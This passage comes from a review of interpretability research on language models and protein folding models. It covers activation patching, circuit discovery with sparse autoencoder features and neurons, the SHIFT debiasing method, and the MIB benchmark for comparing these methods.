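They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation. They computed Jacobians for subjects followed only by the neutral phrase "is known for", and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with agreement at 0.74, and it also predicted agreement in six other models. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends mostly on what the subject's hidden state already contains. On this view, a map to capitals works because a country's hidden state makes its capital prominent, while a person's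 hidden state rarely does this for their father's name.

Relations with very few possible answers, such as gender, are also more linear than the readout predicts, while those with hundreds, such as father and chief executive, are less linear. The agreement scores may be somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the same subjects that they scored.

Their work also shows how much a known weakness of the original test can matter. Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of each answer, and warned that the 69 universities in their data share just 37 first tokens. OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation. GPT-J's 64 percent agreement on universities therefore probably overstates how often the map finds the right university.

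### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Models also need to keep track of facts that appear only in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts that list seven objects in seven boxes and end with an unfinished sentence about one box. A shortened example is "The key is in Box R, the lamp is in Box D, the coin is in Box M. Box D contains the", where the next word should be "lamp". The list names each object before its box, but the last sentence names the box first, so the model cannot answer by finding a matching stretch of text and copying what follows.

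Prakash and colleagues compared the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, which had been trained further on narrower data. Two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, yet they were much better than Llama-7B at tracking what each box contained. The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning had built a new mechanism or improved an existing one.

They began by looking for the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one component to another. They replaced that signal with its value from a prompt with random objects, labels and question, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Working backward from the output, they found the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on. After they removed heads that contributed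 little, 72 remained, in four groups:

1. Five heads at the first mention of the box, in the list, gather information from that part of the prompt.
2. Twenty heads at the box's label in the question detect the position of the right object in the list.
3. Seven heads pass this position to the last token.
4. Forty heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

The model locates the answer before retrieving it. To check this, Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of the position heads from a prompt whose answer came third in the list and inserted them into a different prompt. The model then tended to name the third object in the new list. They could not confirm the role of the first five heads this way, so they inferred it from where those heads attend.

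In the next test, each model ran with only these 72 heads working normally. Every other head gave its average output, and all the MLP layers were left unchanged. Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time.

| Model | Further training | Full model | 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
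| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The circuit from the base model therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the arithmetic models' accuracy, and it performs better in them than in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads with the same four groups. They describe these as approximately containing the original circuit, though each includes only 54 of its 72 heads.

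To find out which step had improved, they introduced cross-model activation patching. Both models receive the same prompt, and the researcher copies the outputs of chosen heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information, the base model should not be able to use the imported values.

Importing a fine-tuned model's outputs for the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 66 percent to 82 percent, matching the fine-tuned models. Importing the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also produced a substantial gain, which is arguably stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. The fetching heads' outputs already contain the answer, so copying them is close to copying the fine-tuned model's answer, whereas an imported position helps only if the base model can still use it to find the object.

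Even in Llama-7B, the 72 heads are only part of the mechanism. When Prakash and colleagues disabled all forty fetching heads, the circuit scored zero but the full model still scored 19 percent, so other heads can partly do the same job. Some heads in the base model also seem to reduce its accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B with only the 175 heads of the Goat-7B circuit, its accuracy rose to 77 percent, well above that of the complete model. The base model therefore already had some of the ability that appeared after arithmetic training. These results cover one task and models with 7 billion weights, and Prakash and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning usually works this way.

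### Beliefs in a two-character story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a later joint paper, found a similar use of position in much larger models. The researchers wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does.

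Many models could not do this reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 72 percent of the time when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 31 percent when it did. Prakash and colleagues therefore analyzed three models that scored above 80 percent on both versions.

| Model | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
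| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

They call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, moves to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention at the later token picks out the earlier one and brings the payload forward. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because the model can label information without working out every possible answer in advance.

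For the question about Bob and the bottle, the steps in Llama-3-70B are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states of "Bob" and "bottle" contain markers for "first character" and "first object", which Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. "Carla" and "cup" have the markers for second place.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the hidden state of "beer" contains copies of Bob's and the bottle's markers, together with a marker of its own, "first drink".
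3. By about layer 34, the markers for the Bob and the bottle named in the question have reached the last token. They match the copies stored at "beer", so attention retrieves the marker "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token's hidden state contains "first drink" but not yet the word "beer".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, "first drink" serves as a pointer back to the same token, and attention retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

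The most informative test separates the last two steps. Suppose the original question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the second story into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This happened because the state copied at those layers contained "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

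They tested the earlier steps in the same way, measuring intervention accuracy, the share of the 80 cases in which the model gave the answer they predicted. For instance, swapping the markers on the characters and containers should not change the answer by itself, because the address and pointer change together and still match. When they also held the hidden states of the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model switched to the other drink.

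If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a third lookback. The sentence about visibility produces its own marker, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. Patching only that sentence changes the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the later tokens changes it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changes only if both are patched, as expected if the model is still matching a pointer to an address. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but this cannot be determined from two-character stories.

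Prakash and colleagues got matching results from the same interventions in the models with 14 billion and 405 billion weights. In those models they replaced only whole hidden states, whereas in Llama-3-70B they had also isolated the smaller set of directions that carries each marker. All three models could still do the task with three characters when the story did not mention visibility, but none could do it consistently when the story mentioned it.

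It is debatable how much these results reveal about beliefs. In these stories, nobody changes a container's contents after filling it, so a character can lack a belief but cannot hold a false one. When a story doesn't mention visibility, the model only has to look up who filled what. Prakash and colleagues found similar layer ranges for Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing test that includes false beliefs. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories lack the structure needed to repeat all the experiments. The directions that carry the markers also differed between the two datasets.

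### The same tests in protein folding models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three models that predict this shape. The core of each model is a stack of about 48 blocks that updates two sets of vectors. The sequence representation has one vector for each amino acid, and the pairwise representation has one for each pair of amino acids.

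The experiments concern two common local shapes, the helix (a coil) and the hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. Lu and colleagues ran a protein with a hairpin through the model and copied its vectors into the helical region of another protein, or did the reverse. Standard software then classified the shape in the predicted structure. When they copied both representations in every block, the new shape appeared in about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts.

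The researchers repeated the successful cases with a patch in only one block and found two stages in all three models. Patching the sequence representation worked in blocks 0 to 7. At block 0, it succeeded in about 40 percent of these cases, or about 16 percent of all the original attempts. Patching the pairwise representation began to work at around block 25 and peaked near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold.

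In the first stage, ESMFold moves chemical information from single amino acids into its representations of amino acid pairs. When Lu and colleagues cut off this route in the early blocks, sequence patches produced almost no hairpins. The information includes electric charge. They found a direction in the sequence representation that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids, and used it to give two neighboring helices opposite charges. Some of the helices then became hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart.

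In the second stage, the pairwise representation comes to act as a distance map. A linear probe could predict the distance between two amino acids from their pair vector, explaining about 90 percent of the variance in late blocks. Shifting the vectors to represent shorter distances also produced hairpins.

These results show that the method is not specific to language. It needs only access to the model's internal values and an output that a program can classify. With proteins, researchers can also check an intervention's effect against physics, which predicts that opposite charges attract and like charges repel. Most language tasks lack such a check.

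Lu and colleagues also patched between models, as the entity-tracking study had done. Their models had been trained separately, so the team first had to fit a linear map from one model's pairwise vectors to another's. Late-block patches into ESMFold produced the new shape in about 22 percent of cases with ESMFold's own vectors, 15 percent with OpenFold's and 10 percent with Boltz-1's. The three models therefore seem to encode shape in related ways, though much of the information is lost in the mapping.

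The altered structures are not realistic proteins. The models assign them low confidence, some have overlapping atoms or broken chains, and Lu and colleagues could not find amino acid sequences that would fold into them. The tests cover only short stretches of 12 to 25 amino acids, so contacts between distant parts of a protein may form differently.

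## Finding circuits, and testing the methods that find them

The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B contains 72 attention heads, and researchers needed further experiments to work out what each group of heads did. This is difficult partly because a head or neuron usually has several unrelated roles. If a neuron responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers, finding it in a circuit gives little information about what the circuit does. Researchers could already search for units with a single meaning, but they had to start with a guess about the mechanism and data that isolated it, so they were unlikely to find unexpected mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that doesn't require such a guess.

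### Circuits made of features

Their units come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector x from inside the model as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and the coefficient fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large coefficients, so most coefficients are zero. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and hidden states of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as x has dimensions.

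The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in x, too much to ignore, so the method treats each error ε as a node of the circuit alongside the features. Features and errors together reproduce the model's computation exactly, and the error nodes mark the part that the features do not explain.

The search for a circuit has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m. Here m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
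2. Run the model on both inputs and record each node's two values, a_clean and a_patch.
3. Estimate each node's indirect effect on m when its value changes from a_clean to a_patch.
4. Keep the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, then filter the connections between them in the same way.

Measuring every indirect effect exactly would take a separate run for each node. Marks and colleagues instead start from a first-order approximation:

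indirect effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm, taken at a_clean, is the rate at which m changes with the node's value. Multiplying it by the difference between the two values gives the estimate. Estimates for all nodes together require just two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. The formula underestimates some effects in the earliest layers, so in their experiments Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values.

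They tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the model must match a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. To score a circuit C, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node replaced. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When they ran the same search on neurons, meaning single dimensions of the same vectors, about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

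The error nodes make this comparison unfair, because a neuron is one number while an error node is a whole vector that may contain many kinds of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for hidden states badly disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. All the scores also leave out the first layers, where nodes tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

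A circuit small enough to read in full explains much less. For sentences with a relative clause, such as the one about the athlete, a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A largely overlapping circuit handles phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars".

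### SHIFT: removing what a classifier should ignore

Readable units let a person change a model without new labeled data. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

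They then found the 67-feature circuit behind its answers. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those promoting words associated with women, and set them to zero. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
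|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of outputs that match the person's gender, so 50 percent is chance. After SHIFT and further training, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. The neuron version did worse even though its neurons were chosen with labels that SHIFT never used. Marks and colleagues also planned to choose neurons by inspecting them, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

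The test used only two professions and a very small model. The researchers who judged the features had also designed the experiment around gender, so it is unclear how well SHIFT would work for someone who did not already know the classifier's flaw.

### Circuits that differ from token to token

Because the biographies vary in length, Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over all the tokens of a text. Most automatic methods for finding circuits did the same. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can rank components wrongly in two ways.

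Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connection between two components has an effect of +100 at one token and −95 at another. The effects sum to 5, so the method discards the connection even though it matters a great deal. Another connection, with an effect of 3 at each of 40 tokens, totals 120 and ranks above one with an effect of 100 at a single decisive token.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on a standard task, indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". Cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the connections ranked in the top 1 percent, and overestimation changed 17.5 percent. Rankings made the same way from different samples of the data differed by less than 4 percent.

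Their method, PEAP, scores each connection separately at each token, and also scores connections between tokens, which run through attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, then uses the result to mix those tokens' value vectors. PEAP replaces one query, key or value at a time, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient, as in the formula above.

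Scoring by position requires matching tokens across sentences of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues do this with a schema that divides every example into the same sequence of labeled spans, so "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the schemas and applied them to the data. In one version, its input also included information about which tokens most influenced the model under study.

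On three tasks, position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. In one task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", they needed several orders of magnitude fewer. Schemas written with the information about influential tokens worked about as well as human-written ones. On the year task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span when it didn't have that information, while the better schemas separated the first two digits from the last two.

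The approach still needs examples with the same spans in the same order, and much ordinary text does not have this structure. The researchers also dropped up to a tenth of the data because Claude failed to produce valid labels for it.

### A common test for the methods

Each of these papers compared its method with a few rivals on tasks its authors chose. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with fixed data, public leaderboards and a hidden test set. Its contribution statement credits the concept to Belinkov and lists Bau only among the editors, which fits Belinkov's larger role in the partnership's papers on methods. The paper lists Arad, Nikankin, Reusch and Tutek as affiliated with the Technion.

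The four main tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. Four of the models are existing language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The team trained a fifth to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods' results against it.

The first of MIB's two tracks, circuit localization, tests methods that find circuits. Earlier work had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and these conflict when a circuit outperforms the full model, as the 175-head circuit did in Llama-7B. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, then

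CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A CMD near 0 means that its circuits behave like the full model, including any components that make the model worse. Averaging over circuit sizes prevents a method from winning through a lucky threshold.

The best method overall was a gradient method that Belinkov had developed with Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The integrated gradients from *Sparse Feature Circuits* came close, and did best at recovering the known circuit. Exact activation patching, which the gradient methods approximate, was less reliable. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. It also tests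 connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The second track, causal variable localization, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, such as addition with a carried one. The ones digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has found the carry, copying the part of the hidden state it identified from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. This track adds a fifth dataset, on the countries, continents and languages of cities.

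Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains new directions to maximize this score. The other methods start with existing units, such as neurons (here, single dimensions of a hidden state) or SAE features, and learn which of them to swap. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Quantity | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, color questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
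| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Carried one in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm being tested. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since both go through the same selection procedure. Neurons averaged 1 to 14 points higher than features in all 16 comparisons across two models. At each method's best layer, features led in three cases, by one point each. No method convincingly found the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use one, or may store it in a form that these methods miss.

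The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and got the strongest CPR results. Another, from Belinkov's group, discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Its method did especially well on CMD but failed on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where it scored 0.45.

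In the second track, a single team added nonlinear functions to DAS, which raised the average on Llama from 58 to 70 percent for countries and from 75 to as much as 84 percent for continents. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may construct a quantity that the model never uses, which is also a weakness of probing classifiers.

### Features against neurons

MIB's result appears to contradict the 2024 finding that features give much smaller circuits than neurons. A third comparison, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), helps explain the difference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they repeated the subject-verb test on Llama-3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs and also tried a different kind of neuron.

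The MLP activations are the numbers that enter an MLP layer's second weight matrix, the vector that ROME treats as a key. Marks and colleagues had taken their MLP neurons from the layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the layer applying its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which makes the network more likely to give individual activations distinct roles. The output has no such preferred set of dimensions.

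With integrated gradients, circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap when they switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear while computing gradients. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful.

| | Marks and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
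|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | Mainly Llama-3.1 8B |
| Task | Subject-verb agreement | Multiple choice, addition, facts about cities | Subject-verb agreement |
| Neurons | Dimensions of hidden states, attention outputs and MLP outputs | Dimensions of hidden states | MLP activations, and the 2024 kinds |
| Same for both units | Model, data, gradient method | Model, data, selection procedure | Model, data, gradient method |
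| Measure | Size of circuit needed | Success in swapping one quantity | Size of circuit needed |
| Result | Features far ahead | Neurons ahead | About equal |

The 2024 result therefore holds for the neurons it tested, but not for MLP activations. MIB addresses a different question, since a unit can be good for isolating one known quantity but poor for building small circuits. The error nodes also remain a problem when comparing circuit sizes, because Arora and colleagues allowed them in the SAE circuits too, while neurons taken directly from the model leave no unexplained remainder.

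Neither of the later comparisons measures how easily a person can understand the units, which SHIFT depends on. In 2024, crowdworkers rated SAE features as much more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons they rated were of the older kind. Arora and colleagues used automatically written descriptions of MLP neurons to study how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Scaling a single neuron up or down could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

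### Choosing a mediator

The choice between features and neurons is one case of a general problem in causal mediation analysis, that of deciding what counts as a mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field according to the mediators researchers use. *Computational Linguistics* published the survey in March 2026 with a new subtitle.

Whole layers are the coarsest mediators. A model has few of them, so even slow methods can test them all, but each layer holds so much information that finding an important one explains little. Neurons and attention heads are finer, and a program can still test each one. But most have several roles, and testing every group of them soon becomes impossible because n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups.

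Directions that combine many neurons, such as SAE features, are often easier to interpret than single neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to train a separate component to find them, and that training can introduce errors. Subspaces made of several directions can hold more complex quantities, but finding them usually takes labeled data and a prior hypothesis. Some information may not fit any of these forms. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Mueller and colleagues call for more work on nonlinear mediators.

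For explaining a behavior without a prior hypothesis, they suggest starting with fine-grained units found without labels, such as SAE features, if there is enough computing power. The results on MLP activations now make neurons an alternative that needs less computing power. For checking a specific hypothesis, they recommend subspaces found with methods like DAS, and results from MIB later supported this.

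A researcher who only wants to know where in a model something happens can test layers, heads or neurons directly, with causal tracing or a faster approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that knowing the location can also help with editing the model, but they cite Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not identify the best layer to edit.
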